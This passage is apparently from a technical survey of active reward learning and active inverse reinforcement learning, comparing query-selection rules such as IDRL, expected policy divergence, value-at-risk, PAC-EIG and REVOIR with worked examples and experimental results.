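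This helps because recommendation sets are easier to optimize. Adding an option to a set improves it less the more options the set already has, a property known as submodularity, so a system can build a good set by repeatedly adding the option that improves it most. Viappiani and Boutilier's *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries: There Is No Exploration/Exploitation Tradeoff!* also studies the same connection for minimax regret.

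The result applies only when the options in the question are things the system could actually choose, so a robot would have to show complete behaviors. It doesn't cover ratings of single states or comparisons of short clips, and it concerns only the next question. For people who make mistakes, Viappiani and Boutilier give worst-case guarantees under two models of error, one with a constant error rate and one in which close choices produce more mistakes.

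Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, brought the idea into reinforcement learning. Their agent shows one new trajectory at a time, and the person says whether it is better than the best one so far. The agent describes a trajectory by the fraction of time it spends in each kind of situation, a vector u, and assumes that the person's utility is ⟨w, u⟩ for some unknown weights w. It then looks for the policy whose trajectories have the highest value of

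E[ max(⟨w, u⟩, ⟨w, u_best⟩) ]

with the expectation over all weights that fit the earlier answers. Averaging over those weights was too slow, so Akrour and colleagues split them into weights that favor the new trajectory and weights that favor the old one. They represented each group by a single vector and roughly estimated its probability. They acknowledge that this loses the guarantees of the exact score. Keeping the old trajectory as one of the two options also departs from the theorem, which requires a free choice of both.

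Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two simulated tasks, driving a car up a hill and choosing drug doses for cancer patients, with a program answering the questions. On both tasks, it caught up with inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 comparisons, averaged over 101 runs. Inverse reinforcement learning needed only seven iterations on the first task and two on the second, but it started with an expert demonstration. Since they did not test a version that showed randomly chosen policies, we can learn little from these results about how much the selection rule contributed. In a separate artificial test with up to 100 dimensions, their approximation beat random selection, but random selection caught up as the number of dimensions grew.

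### Improvement over the best reward seen

The expected value of information is easy to confuse with expected improvement, a rule from Bayesian optimization, which searches for the highest point of a function that is expensive to evaluate. Expected improvement scores a question by how far its answer is likely to exceed the highest answer so far:

EI(q) = E[ max(0, y − y_best) ]

Expected improvement measures how much a single rating improves, whereas V(q) measures how much the return of the chosen policy improves. A third rule, expected policy divergence, measures how much an answer would change the policy, whether or not the change raises the return.

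Lindner and colleagues built an environment called Junction to show why the highest reward can be the wrong target. Fifteen states with zero reward lead to a fork between two paths of five states each. On both paths, the agent drifts left or right at random whatever it does, so its only decision that matters is at the fork. Every state on the lower path has a reward of 0.8, while the rewards on the upper path rise from 0.26 to 0.91 and average 0.62. A search for the highest reward leads to the upper path, but the agent collects more reward on the lower one.

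The right choice depends on each path's average reward, so finding the best state on each path is not enough. Suppose the learner has noiseless ratings of only the last state of each path. With the Gaussian process that Lindner and colleagues used, which assumes that nearby states have similar rewards, it would predict an average of about 0.72 for the upper path and 0.64 for the lower, and wrongly choose the upper path. A rating near the start of the upper path would help correct this. Expected improvement may eventually lead to such a rating, because it also favors uncertain states, but it does not prioritize learning the averages.

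IDRL found better policies on Junction than expected improvement did, and it used fewer ratings. There is a small doubt about this baseline because Lindner and colleagues' printed formula for expected improvement uses the variance where the standard formula uses the standard deviation. If their code does the same, their results for the baseline apply to a slightly different rule.

### The question that would change the policy most

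Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, had a robot learn a reward function and a policy at the same time, asking a person to rate some of its attempts. They chose the attempts with rules from Bayesian optimization. These rules can keep refining the reward model in places the policy no longer visits, which led Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015), in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, to propose expected policy divergence. It works as follows:

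1. Update the policy using the current reward model. This gives a baseline policy, π̃.
2. For each attempt the person might rate, imagine a rating drawn from the reward model's prediction.
3. Add the imagined rating to the data, update the reward model, and repeat the policy update from the same starting point. This gives another policy, π*.
4. Measure how far π* is from π̃ and average over the imagined ratings.
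5. Show the person the attempt with the largest average, provided it exceeds a set threshold, and ask for a real rating.

The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

EPD(q) = E[ KL(π* ‖ π̃) ]

Step 3 takes a lot of computation because it requires a new reward model and a new policy update for every imagined rating of every attempt. Daniel and colleagues therefore tried using just two ratings per attempt, one standard deviation above and below the prediction. They left out the prediction itself because a rating that matches it would not change the expected rewards. They also tried only the high rating or only the low one. The two-rating and low-rating versions needed the fewest questions to reach the same performance, and the high-rating version needed more.

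On a simulated five-jointed arm, expected policy divergence performed as well as probability of improvement, a rule that scores the chance of beating the best rating so far, with fewer questions. Under expected policy divergence, the robot asked most of its questions early and stopped once the policy had settled, after about 400 attempts, whereas under probability of improvement it kept asking. When Daniel and colleagues removed some hand-made restrictions on which attempts the robot could ask about, probability of improvement needed almost twice as many questions, but expected policy divergence was barely affected. On a simulated task of swinging a pendulum upright, expected policy divergence did slightly better than probability of improvement with less than half as many questions.

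A real robot then learned the pendulum task in all three trials, with an average of about eight ratings. This is impressively few, but the researchers were the raters, and the real-robot test did not compare the rule with another. The robot also learned to grasp a weighted box in three trials, with 6, 12 and 27 ratings, though a thumb joint failed during the last trial. The grasping experiments used probability of improvement, so they support learning from ratings in general but don't test expected policy divergence.

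### Why a large change need not be a gain

In Lindner and colleagues' gridworlds, IDRL found better policies than expected policy divergence from the same number of queries. They argue that expected policy divergence has the wrong objective. A question can be valuable only if some answer would change the policy, but the size of that change is a poor predictor of how much the policy improves.

The policy-change score counts the states in which the two policies take different actions. The Kullback-Leibler divergence was unusable because the policies were deterministic. If a high rating for a food in a sealed room would redirect the agent in all 30 cells of the room, the score would be 30, even though the agent can never get there. Another rating might reverse a single turn near the agent's starting point and add several points to its return, for a score of 1. On Junction, the fork is the only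 state where the action matters. As long as the planner breaks ties consistently, every question whose imagined answer would reverse the choice there gets the same score, whether the expected gain is 0.01 or 10.

The gridworld version also scored each query using only an imagined high rating, the shortcut that did worst in the original tests. Suppose the robot on the food map currently favors the apple route. A high rating for the apple would confirm that choice, so the question would score 0, even though a low rating would send the robot to the corn. The gridworld experiment therefore tested one simplified version of the rule, with a different measure of change and a complete new plan instead of a small policy update.

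The heavy computation is harder to fix. A 10 × 10 gridworld has 4,950 pairs of cells to compare, and the rule must compute a new plan for each pair before every question. IDRL computes five plans, one for each candidate policy. Lindner and colleagues left expected policy divergence out of their corridor and neural-network tests because it required too much computation.

### Uncertainty and value

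IDRL avoids these problems by measuring differences in return, but its first step, which picks the pair of policies with the most uncertain difference, can also spend questions on a decision that is already clear. Suppose there are two pairs, with normal beliefs about each difference:

| Pair | Mean difference | Standard deviation | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 0.0000001 |
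| B | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

IDRL picks pair A because its standard deviation is twice as large, which gives it 1 bit more entropy. But the leading policy in pair A is five standard deviations ahead, so learning the exact difference would almost never change the choice. In pair B, the learner can only guess which policy is better, and learning the exact difference would raise its expected return by 0.40 points.

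Thompson sampling usually keeps IDRL from considering pair A. The trailing policy becomes a candidate only if it is optimal for a sampled reward function, and it would beat the leader in about one draw in 3.5 million. This protection is weaker when the mean difference is smaller relative to its standard deviation. With a mean difference of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, the trailing policy would beat the leader in 2.3% of draws, so it has up to an 11% chance of appearing among five candidates. If it appears, IDRL still prefers this pair to pair B, although perfect information about the pair is worth only 0.017 points.

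The protection also depends on drawing new candidate policies as answers come in. Two policies may look equally good when the learner first draws them, but later answers may make one look far better. If the learner keeps the old candidates to save computation, the other policy stays in the set, and IDRL can keep asking about it as long as the difference in return between the two has the largest variance.

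A learner could instead calculate V(q) among its candidates. This would require no extra planning, because the learner would only compute each candidate's expected return after each possible answer and take the highest. It would ignore pair A but still undervalue questions that help only in combination. None of Lindner and colleagues' five baselines uses this rule, so their experiments do not show whether IDRL's use of entropy helps or hurts compared with estimating the gain directly.

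### When an assistant should ask for clarification

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares value with information gain, though in a different setting. Its method, REVOIR, helps a language-model assistant decide whether to ask about an ambiguous request or act on it. The assistant is uncertain about what the user meant, which determines how good a response is.

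In the question-answering tests, the assistant lists five things the user might have meant and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It drafts five clarifying questions and simulates the user's answer to each one under each meaning. After every simulated answer, it updates the weights, drafts a response, and estimates how well that response would serve the user. It then subtracts a penalty for long messages and asks the best question only if that question scores higher than responding immediately. If the user can correct a bad response, REVOIR also counts the information from that correction, which raises the estimated value of responding first.

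To test the difference between value and information gain, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a second version of REVOIR, called REIGN, which replaces the quality of the response with the certainty of the belief. Both answered queries from CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous queries, while another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user and graded the answers from 0 to 1. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B and the largest word budget, REVOIR scored 0.553 after asking an average of 5.6 questions, and REIGN scored 0.536 after 9.1. With the smallest budget, each asked roughly two questions, and REVOIR scored 0.537 and REIGN 0.526.

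These gaps are small, but the usable range was also narrow, from 0.495 for answering without any clarification to 0.619 for a model that already had the correct answer and only rephrased it. The saving in questions is clearer. When users could correct the assistant, REVOIR's total of questions and corrections fell to 3.9 at the largest budget, while REIGN's rose to 10.2.

REVOIR did not win every comparison. Sampling 20 responses from the same small model and choosing among them scored 0.564 with about as many questions as REVOIR, but used more than three times as much text. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, direct answers that covered several interpretations beat all the methods that asked questions, though the grading did not penalize these answers for their length.

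The second test, ADAPT, involves household tasks such as making an omelet for someone with unstated preferences. The table gives results for simulated people whose preferences were not in the training data or examples. "Separate" means the assistant tracked the probability of each preference by itself, and "joint" means it tracked whole sets of preferences.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
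|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Model trained to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Prompted to reason before acting (ReAct) | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| REVOIR, separate, with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, joint, with examples | 50.2% | 2.4 |
| REVOIR, separate, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, joint, no examples | 33.0% | 2.0 |

The best version satisfied more preferences than the trained model with about a fifth as many questions. But without examples, the joint version did no better than ReAct, so much of the improvement came from how the assistant represented its beliefs. The ADAPT results don't include REIGN, so the question-answering test is the only direct evidence for value over information gain.

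Simulated users answered the questions in both tests. In a small check on the question-answering task, people agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 conversations about whether the final answer would have satisfied the user. When people preferred one of two answers, the automatic grader agreed with them in 41 of 57 cases, which makes it fairly noisy for detecting differences of 0.01 or 0.02.

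## Rules that measure disagreement about behavior

A learner can also choose questions without estimating what the answers would be worth. It draws several hypotheses from its posterior, works out the best behavior under each one, and asks about the situations where the behaviors differ. If every plausible hypothesis leads to the same behavior, the learner has no reason to ask more questions.

### Query by disagreement

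Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, adapted this idea from query by committee, a method for training classifiers that asks for a label when two classifiers drawn from the posterior disagree. Their learner never models a reward. Its posterior is a distribution over policies, one of which is the target the person has in mind, and the person says which of two short runs looks more like that target. The learner finds each question as follows:

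1. Draw a starting state from a distribution that the designer supplies.
2. Draw two policies from the posterior.
3. Simulate short runs of both policies from that state and measure how far apart they are, adding up the distances between their states and actions at each step.
4. If the average distance exceeds a threshold, show the person one run of each policy. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The threshold also keeps the questions easy to answer. In the learner's model, the closer a run is to what the target policy would have done, the more likely a person is to pick it. Wilson and colleagues set the threshold so that if one of the two policies were the target and always behaved the same way, the person would recognize it at least 95% of the time.

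They also tested a more selective rule, expected belief change, which generates many pairs of runs and picks the one whose answer should shift the posterior most. On Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley, 50 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 500 random ones. Query by disagreement did slightly worse than expected belief change on three of the four tasks but needed only about a tenth of the computation. Both rules also clearly beat random questions on Cart Pole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart. On the other two tasks, swinging up a two-link robot and balancing a bicycle, they did only slightly better than random.

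The random baseline drew its policies from the prior, so it did not use the person's answers. Some of the gain over it on Mountain Car and Cart Pole could therefore come from showing the person plausible policies rather than from searching for disagreement.

Two policies can also be far apart by the distance in step 3 and still earn the same return. For example, they might take different routes around a wall to reach the same apple in the same number of steps. Query by disagreement would ask which route the person prefers. The answer is useful if the aim is to copy a particular behavior, but not if the aim is only to maximize return.

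Learners with neural-network reward models often use a measure of disagreement that takes less computation. They train several reward models on the same answers and ask about the clips on which the models' predictions vary most. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) used this rule, and OPRL, one of the methods compared with IDRL earlier, works on the same principle. This rule needs no planner, but it measures disagreement about the person's answer rather than about what to do.

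Suppose two reward models for the food map both rank the apple above the corn, but one puts the cherry 2 points above the pear and the other puts it 2 points below. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first gives the cherry an 88% chance of being preferred and the second gives it 12%, so the ensemble rule selects that comparison, although the robot's best route is the same under both. The rule can also miss differences that affect the best policy. Two models that differ by only 0.1 points per step predict nearly the same answers about short clips, but over 100 steps the difference adds up to 10 points and can easily change which policy is best.

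### Equivalence regions

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a learner can group its hypotheses by the behavior they lead to. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019) did this in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, a year before they proposed maximum regret. A person marks roads, speed limits and areas to avoid on the map of an industrial site, and the robot learns how much extra travel time each rule is worth. The robot keeps one probability for each equivalence region, which is the set of all weight vectors that share a best path.

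A comparison of paths P and Q divides the weight vectors into those that favor P and those that favor Q. If the person is right with probability p, the chance of the answer "P" is

- p for a region that lies entirely on P's side,
- 1 − p for a region that lies entirely on Q's side,
- ½ for a region that the boundary cuts in two.

In the last case, the robot treats the answer as a coin toss and learns nothing about where in the region the true weights lie. This can happen to the delivery robot from the maximum-regret section. If a puddle adds x points to the cost, the wet route costs 4 + 2x, the middle route 6 + x, and the dry route 10. The wet route is best when x is below 2, the middle route when x is between 2 and 4, and the dry route when x is above 4. Wet and dry cost the same at x = 3, so a comparison of the two cuts the middle region in half. If the three regions start out equally likely,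 p is 0.85, and the person picks the wet route, the probabilities become 57% for wet, 33% for middle and 10% for dry. The answer is evidence that x is below 3, but the robot cannot record that, within the middle region, x is now more likely to be below 3 than above it.

The rule for choosing questions is a version of volume removal computed over regions, and it has a similar weakness. It gives higher scores to questions with less predictable answers, and an answer is less predictable when the boundary cuts a region. Here, wet against dry scores 0.50 and wet against middle scores 0.47, even though the second comparison cuts no region.

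When a person compares two best paths, the robot always learns something about those paths' regions, because each path is the best one throughout its own region. In bad cases, it learns nothing about any other region. With 100 possible paths and a person who never errs, each question in such a case would rule out only one path, so leaving one would take 99 questions. Questions that split the remaining regions in half would need only seven. Wilde and colleagues later gave this slow convergence as a reason for switching to regret.

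The method still beat volume removal in simulations by Wilde and colleagues, who asked real users to mark up a map of a factory and then simulated the answers. Over 180 trials with 30 questions each, the robot settled on the correct region in 70% of trials, against 40% with volume removal. When the simulated person answered wrongly 20% of the time, the figures fell to 42% and 20%. Wilde and colleagues attribute the gain to the regions differing greatly in size. Volume removal can discard a large part of one region without changing which paths are still plausible. Finding every region is computationally intractable, so in practice the robot works with a sample.

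### Where to ask for a demonstration

A learner can also ask a person to show it what to do. In active inverse reinforcement learning, it picks a state, and an expert either names the right action there or takes control and produces a trajectory. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. The usual model of an imperfect expert is

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q*(s, a))

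where a larger β means a more reliable expert. When two actions are equally good, the expert picks between them at random.

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) introduced the first rule for choosing which state to ask the expert about. The learner asks about the state where its belief about the expert's action probabilities has the highest entropy. Bajgar and colleagues constructed a case where this rule wastes a question. In state A, the first action is worth either 5 or 7 points, with equal probability, and the second is worth 1 point. In state B, each of two actions is independently worth 3 points with probability 0.9 and 2 points otherwise. The entropy is 1 bit in state A and 0.86 bits in state B, so the learner asks about state A, even though it already knows that the first action is best there.

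The answer would also be almost useless for learning the reward. With β = 2, as in the example, the expert picks the first action 99.97% of the time if it is worth 5 and 99.9994% of the time if it is worth 7. These are different hypotheses about the expert, so they add a full bit of entropy, but one observed action gives almost no evidence about which is correct.

Kweon, Hwang and Park's 2023 rule, which Bajgar and colleagues describe, selects starting states for whole trajectories. It predicts the expert's action in each state by averaging over the learner's beliefs, then sums the entropy of those predictions along the expected path. For a single state, that entropy is the first term of reward information gain. The rule leaves out the second term, which subtracts the expert's own randomness. That randomness remains even if the learner knows the reward exactly.

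Asking for demonstrations where the expert's action is hardest to predict can stop learning entirely. Bajgar and colleagues built a gridworld with a "jail" cell that an agent can never leave, where all five actions have the same effect. The expert picks among them at random, so the prediction has an entropy of log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, and the learner asks for a demonstration in the jail every time. A cell where the learner knows that one of two actions is right, but not which, scores only about 1 bit, although a demonstration there would be useful. Two equally good actions are enough to produce a misleading score, and with three or more, a state where demonstrations teach nothing scores higher than this kind of useful state.

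Ties this exact are easy to rule out by hand, but near-ties cause a milder version of the problem. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) tested the same rule on a gridworld with random rewards. The rule beat random selection at first, then leveled off, probably because more of the remaining entropy came from the expert's randomness as the learner's uncertainty shrank. In the same experiments, a whole trajectory was more useful than a single action, but less useful than the same number of actions from separately chosen states. The choice between trajectories and separate actions therefore depends on whether a person finds it easier to drive for a while or to answer many unrelated questions.

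### The risk of the current policy

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) compares the expert's likely behavior with the policy the robot would use. The robot samples reward functions from the posterior and takes the best policy for the most probable one. For every state and sampled reward, it calculates how much return it would lose by following this policy from that state instead of the optimal policy for that reward. A high quantile of these losses, such as the 95th percentile, is the state's value-at-risk. The robot asks for help where the value-at-risk is highest and stops asking when it is below a chosen limit in every state.

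Unlike the entropy rules, the value-at-risk rule ignores uncertainty that the agent can do nothing about. In one of Brown and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent cannot avoid a blue cell from any of the rightmost states. The rule of Lopes and colleagues picks a second question next to a blue cell, while the value-at-risk rule moves on to a yellow cell that the agent could avoid. On 8 × 8 gridworlds with 48 features, value-at-risk reduced the policy's loss faster than the entropy rule or random questions did.

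The robot can also show its own trajectory from a risky state and ask the person to mark the good and bad parts. With these questions, an information-gain method called ARC learned more per question than value-at-risk did, but it took about 866 seconds to choose each question, compared with 0.01 seconds for value-at-risk.

The rule can select questions about states too early on the path. In another of Bajgar and colleagues' examples, a robot passes through two rooms and chooses between two actions in each. In the first room, one action earns 2 points and the other loses 2. In the second, one earns 10 and the other loses 10. The robot does not know which action is which in either room, and γ is 0.9. Starting from the first room, it could choose wrongly twice and fall 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 points short of the best policy. Starting from the second, it could fall at most 20 short. Value-at-risk therefore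 favors a question about the first room, although most of the risk there comes from the choice in the second. If the robot is equally likely to start in either room, its expected regret is 10.5. A reliable answer about the first room would lower this to 9.5, and one about the second would lower it to 1.

### Information about whether each action is right

PAC-EIG, the rule that Bajgar and colleagues propose, charges each loss to the decision that causes it. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard from the first section: a regret of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The immediate regret of the learner's policy π in state s is

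V*(s) − Q*(s, π(s))

where V*(s) is the best possible return from s. This is the loss from making one choice with π and acting optimally afterward. In the two-room example, the first room's immediate regret is at most 4, because the mistake in the second room no longer counts toward it.

For every state and every alternative action, the learner then labels its own choice:

- "correct" if the alternative is no better,
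- "approximately correct" if the alternative is better by less than (1 − γ)ε,
- "not correct" if the alternative is better by (1 − γ)ε or more.

The factor 1 − γ spreads the permitted loss over time. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, each decision may lose up to 0.1 points, and 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1. The learner does not know the true labels, but each reward function it samples implies a complete set. It asks for the demonstration with the largest expected information gain about the labels:

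I(τ; E | s₀)

where τ is the expert's trajectory from s₀ and E is the set of labels. To estimate this, the learner simulates expert trajectories for each sampled reward and checks how much more likely they are once it knows the labels. In the jail, every action is certainly correct, so the gain is zero. The same is true in state A of the earlier example, where the learner knows the best action but not its exact reward.

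The guarantee concerns how many single-action questions the learner needs. If no policy meets the PAC standard yet, the learner's current choice in some state has a probability of at least δ/S of being "not correct", where S is the number of states. With A actions, that choice also has a probability of at least 1/A of being the best, because between questions the learner uses the action most likely to be optimal. The expert would behave differently in these two cases, so watching the expert there must yield at least

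δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (4A²(A − 1)³S)

nats of information. The labels have only finite entropy to begin with, so the learner must eventually meet the standard. Dividing that entropy by the minimum gain bounds the expected number of questions.

Bajgar and colleagues assume that the states and actions are finite, that the learner knows how the environment works, and that the expert follows the model above with a known β. The probability in the guarantee is based on the learner's own beliefs, so a bad prior could make a poor policy look safe. They describe the result as the first of its kind for noisy demonstrations, although Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, already derived a sample-complexity bound for a different active rule.

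The bound is far too loose to use for planning how many questions to ask. With 100 states, 5 actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, it is about 130 billion questions. On a 10 × 10 gridworld, a version of the rule met a standard of ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 questions.

Unlike the version in the theorems, that version multiplies each immediate regret by how often the learner's policy visits the state, so mistakes in rarely visited states matter less. On the 10 × 10 grid, where the agent could start in only two cells, the weighted rule reached zero regret over 16 random instances, while reward information gain and value-at-risk did worse. The unweighted PAC-EIG did about as well as those two. The gain therefore came from the weights rather than the labels, but Bajgar and colleagues give the formal guarantee only for the unweighted rule.

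On the 8 × 8 grid mentioned earlier, where aiming at the reward worked about as well as aiming at regret, value-at-risk roughly matched both. The agent could start anywhere on that grid, so almost every state matters and the learner has little to skip. In the jail environment, PAC-EIG and reward information gain both found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 instances, while Kweon and colleagues' rule never left the jail.

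### Agreement under a chosen metric

PAC-EIG has a fixed definition of good behavior. The rule of Ellis and colleagues lets the designer choose one by supplying a metric f that is high when two reward functions are alike in the ways that matter. Ideally, the learner would maximize the expected agreement between its learned reward and the true one. The true reward is unknown, so the learner uses a second draw from its posterior instead. This is reasonable if the posterior is well calibrated, because the true reward can then be treated as another draw from it.

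Let w and w′ be two independent draws. After question Q, the expected agreement is

Σ P(q) E[f(w, w′) | q]

with the sum over possible answers q. This seems to require a new set of samples for every imagined answer. But Bayes' rule gives P(w | q) = P(w) P(q | w) / P(q), and the same holds for w′. Substituting both puts P(q)² in the denominator, and one factor cancels with the P(q) in front:

score(Q) = Σ E[P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(w, w′)] / P(q)

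The expectation now uses the learner's beliefs before the answer, so one set of samples is enough to score the whole pool.

Suppose the robot on the food map does not know whether the apple is worth more than the corn or whether the cherry is worth more than the pear. The four combinations are equally likely, and the person always answers correctly. Let f be 1 if two reward functions have the same best route and 0 otherwise. For the apple-corn question, two randomly drawn reward functions that both predict "apple" always agree on the route, so that answer contributes ¼ × 1 / ½ = ½, and the two answers together score 1. For the cherry-pear question, two that predict the same answer agree on the route only half the time, so the score is ½. If f instead requires the two reward functions to agree on both comparisons, each question scores ½, and the robot has no reason to prefer the one that affects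 its route.

Reward information gain fits the same formula if f is the log of the posterior probability of w after the answer. Because this f does not depend on w′, the average of P(q | w′) cancels with P(q), leaving the expected log posterior probability. This is the negative of the expected posterior entropy, so maximizing it minimizes that entropy. The fit is a little forced, as Ellis and colleagues acknowledge, because this f depends on only one of the two rewards it is supposed to compare and changes with the data.

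Ellis and colleagues also offer a guarantee for metrics that meet two conditions. If the expected agreement never falls on average after a question, and each question helps less the more the learner already knows, then choosing one question at a time achieves at least 63% of the improvement that the best adaptive strategy could. They do not show that any of their metrics meets these conditions, and some natural ones don't. One example is the earlier choice between a cherry worth 7 points and a route with an apple and some corn, each worth 0 or 4, where f is again 1 when two draws have the same best route. Asking about the corn first raises the expected agreement by 0.125. If the robot already knows that the apple is worth 4, the same question raises it by 0.5. The question helps more when the robot knows more, which breaks the second condition, so the guarantee does not apply.

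The experiments used three metrics, none of which needs a planner. The first checks how well each reward predicts the choices that the other implies. The second is the EPIC distance, and the third compares how strongly two rewards favor each trajectory in a fixed set. Simulated people answered all the questions, with about 95% of answers matching the true reward. In each case, the learner asked its questions in one setting and Ellis and colleagues tested the reward in another:

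| Experiment | Questions about | Test on | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Trajectories with 15 normally distributed features | Trajectories where 10 of the features are close to 1 or −1 | 50 |
| Assistive Gym | A simulated Sawyer robot arm feeding a patient | A different arm, the Jaco | 100 |
| Reddit | Comments from a veterinary forum | Comments from a philosophy forum | 50 |

The new rule beat reward information gain in all three experiments, on every metric tested. In the synthetic experiment, each version of the rule also did best on the metric it was designed for. In the Reddit experiment, however, the version built to predict choices also did best on the trajectory metric. Ellis and colleagues suggest that choosing one question at a time may explain this. The Reddit comments were real, but the preferences came from random weights on features such as readability and sentiment,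 so the experiment did not test what people consider good writing.

These results support aiming questions at the setting where the learner will use the reward. They are weaker evidence about which metric to use, because the new rule had examples from the test setting and reward information gain did not. The experiments also did not include IDRL, maximum regret, or policies trained on the learned rewards, so they do not show how much the rule would reduce regret.

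### Choosing the environment for a demonstration

A robot that will work in several places may also be able to choose where the expert demonstrates. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner with a fixed set of environments that share a reward but differ in their dynamics (where the agent starts and where each action takes it). The learner can request demonstrations in any of these environments, and the goal is to infer a reward that leads to good policies in all of them.

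Dynamics determine which parts of a reward affect behavior. On the original food map, knowing the pear's value cannot improve the policy, so a demonstration there would reveal nothing about it. If someone moves a wall so that the robot must choose between the cherry and the pear, the expert's route depends on that value. For each environment, Villin and colleagues calculate a matrix that measures how strongly the optimal policy responds to a small change in each part of the reward. The same matrix describes how much a demonstration in that environment would reveal about the reward and how much an error in the reward would reduce performance there.

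The learner adds up these matrices over the demonstrations so far and looks for the environment that would add the most relative to that total. Suppose it has 100 units of information about the difference between apple and corn, and 1 unit about the difference between cherry and pear. A demonstration on the old map would add 10 units about the first difference, and one on the new map would add 2 units about the second. The relative gains are 10/100 = 0.1 and 2/1 = 2, so the learner picks the new map. If the robot would only ever use the old map, the 2 units about cherry and pear would be useless to it.

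In theory, the learner first has to cycle through all the environments until its estimate of the reward is reliable. After that, its worst loss across the set shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This rate does not depend on the number of environments. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is optimal apart from a known degree of randomness.

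Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, using 100 demonstrations and 20 random seeds. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly diverse" sets, a reward learned in any one environment transferred poorly to every other. In the "unevenly diverse" sets, some environments had much in common and others were unlike the rest.

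| How the learner chose environments | Evenly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Relative information, no initial cycle | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Relative information after an initial cycle | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In the evenly diverse sets, most of the benefit came from using more than one environment, and using them in turn was nearly as good as choosing among them. In the unevenly diverse sets, choosing cut the loss by about a third compared with using them in turn, because the learner could skip environments where it would learn nothing new. When all the training environments gave the same information about the reward, choosing among them made no difference. The version without the initial cycle did best in both columns, although the proof covers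 only the version with that cycle.

The gain was larger with 100 random mazes that shared the same three goals. Without the initial cycle, the learner needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that took 100 when it cycled through the mazes. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, so the learner can infer that no reachable cell is better than another.

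However many demonstrations the learner requests, they cannot reveal a part of the reward that doesn't affect the expert's behavior in any available environment. For example, a robot trained only on maps where the pear is out of reach will have to guess the pear's value on a map where the pear is on the way.

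## How candidate policies and possible questions are generated

Ratings and comparisons, like demonstrations, can leave parts of a reward unknown. How much they reveal depends on which policies the learner considers and which questions it may ask, because an acquisition rule can only rank those candidates.

### Building the candidate set

IDRL's candidates are a small sample of all possible policies. In most of their Gaussian-process experiments, Lindner and colleagues draw five new candidates by Thompson sampling after each answer. If the planner is exact, the chance of drawing a policy equals its posterior probability of being the best, so the designer does not have to choose a probability below which the learner ignores a policy.

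In the neural-network version, training policies from scratch would take too long, so the learner keeps three candidate policies for the whole run and updates them 100 times. At each update, it draws a new reward function for each candidate and trains the candidate on it for another 100,000 steps.

The 200 policies in the Driver test are instead a fixed library, built from the prior before the first question. Such a library can be large because the learner plans only once, but it reflects what was plausible at the start. If the answers rule out all but 1% of the prior, then on average only two of the 200 policies come from reward functions that are still plausible.

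A learner can also start with a complete list of policies and eliminate the inferior ones, as the bandit algorithm RAGE does. A complete list cannot leave out a good policy through an unlucky draw, although misleading answers can still eliminate one. A learner without a complete list could apply elimination to a sampled library, but this would not add any policies missing from the library.

*DAPPER* (2025) builds its set of candidate policies from the training history. In each round, the learner trains a new policy, adds it to the set, and asks people to compare it with an earlier one. It favors pairs that a separate model predicts will be easy to tell apart. The earlier policies come from earlier estimates of the reward, so they may not reflect which rewards are plausible now.

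### When the set misses the best policy

Suppose the learner assigns probability p to the best policy being in some group of similar policies. The chance that N independent draws all miss the group is (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is 10%, this is 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% with five draws and 0.9³ ≈ 73% with three.

| Probability of the group | Missed by 3 draws | Missed by 5 draws | Missed by 200 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 59% | almost never |
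| 1% | 97% | 95% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 82% |

The figures for three draws apply only roughly to the neural-network version, because each candidate policy in that version keeps some of what it learned from earlier reward functions.

To see the effect of leaving out a policy, suppose the delivery robot can take the wet route, the dry route or a six-minute path across a lawn. The penalty for a puddle is equally likely to be 0.5 or 8 points. The penalty for crossing the lawn has a 20% chance of being 1 point and an 80% chance of being 6. Adding minutes and penalty points gives a total of 5 or 20 for the wet route, 10 for the dry route, and 7 or 12 for the lawn route. The lawn route is best only if puddles have the high penalty and the lawn has the low one, which has a 10% probability.

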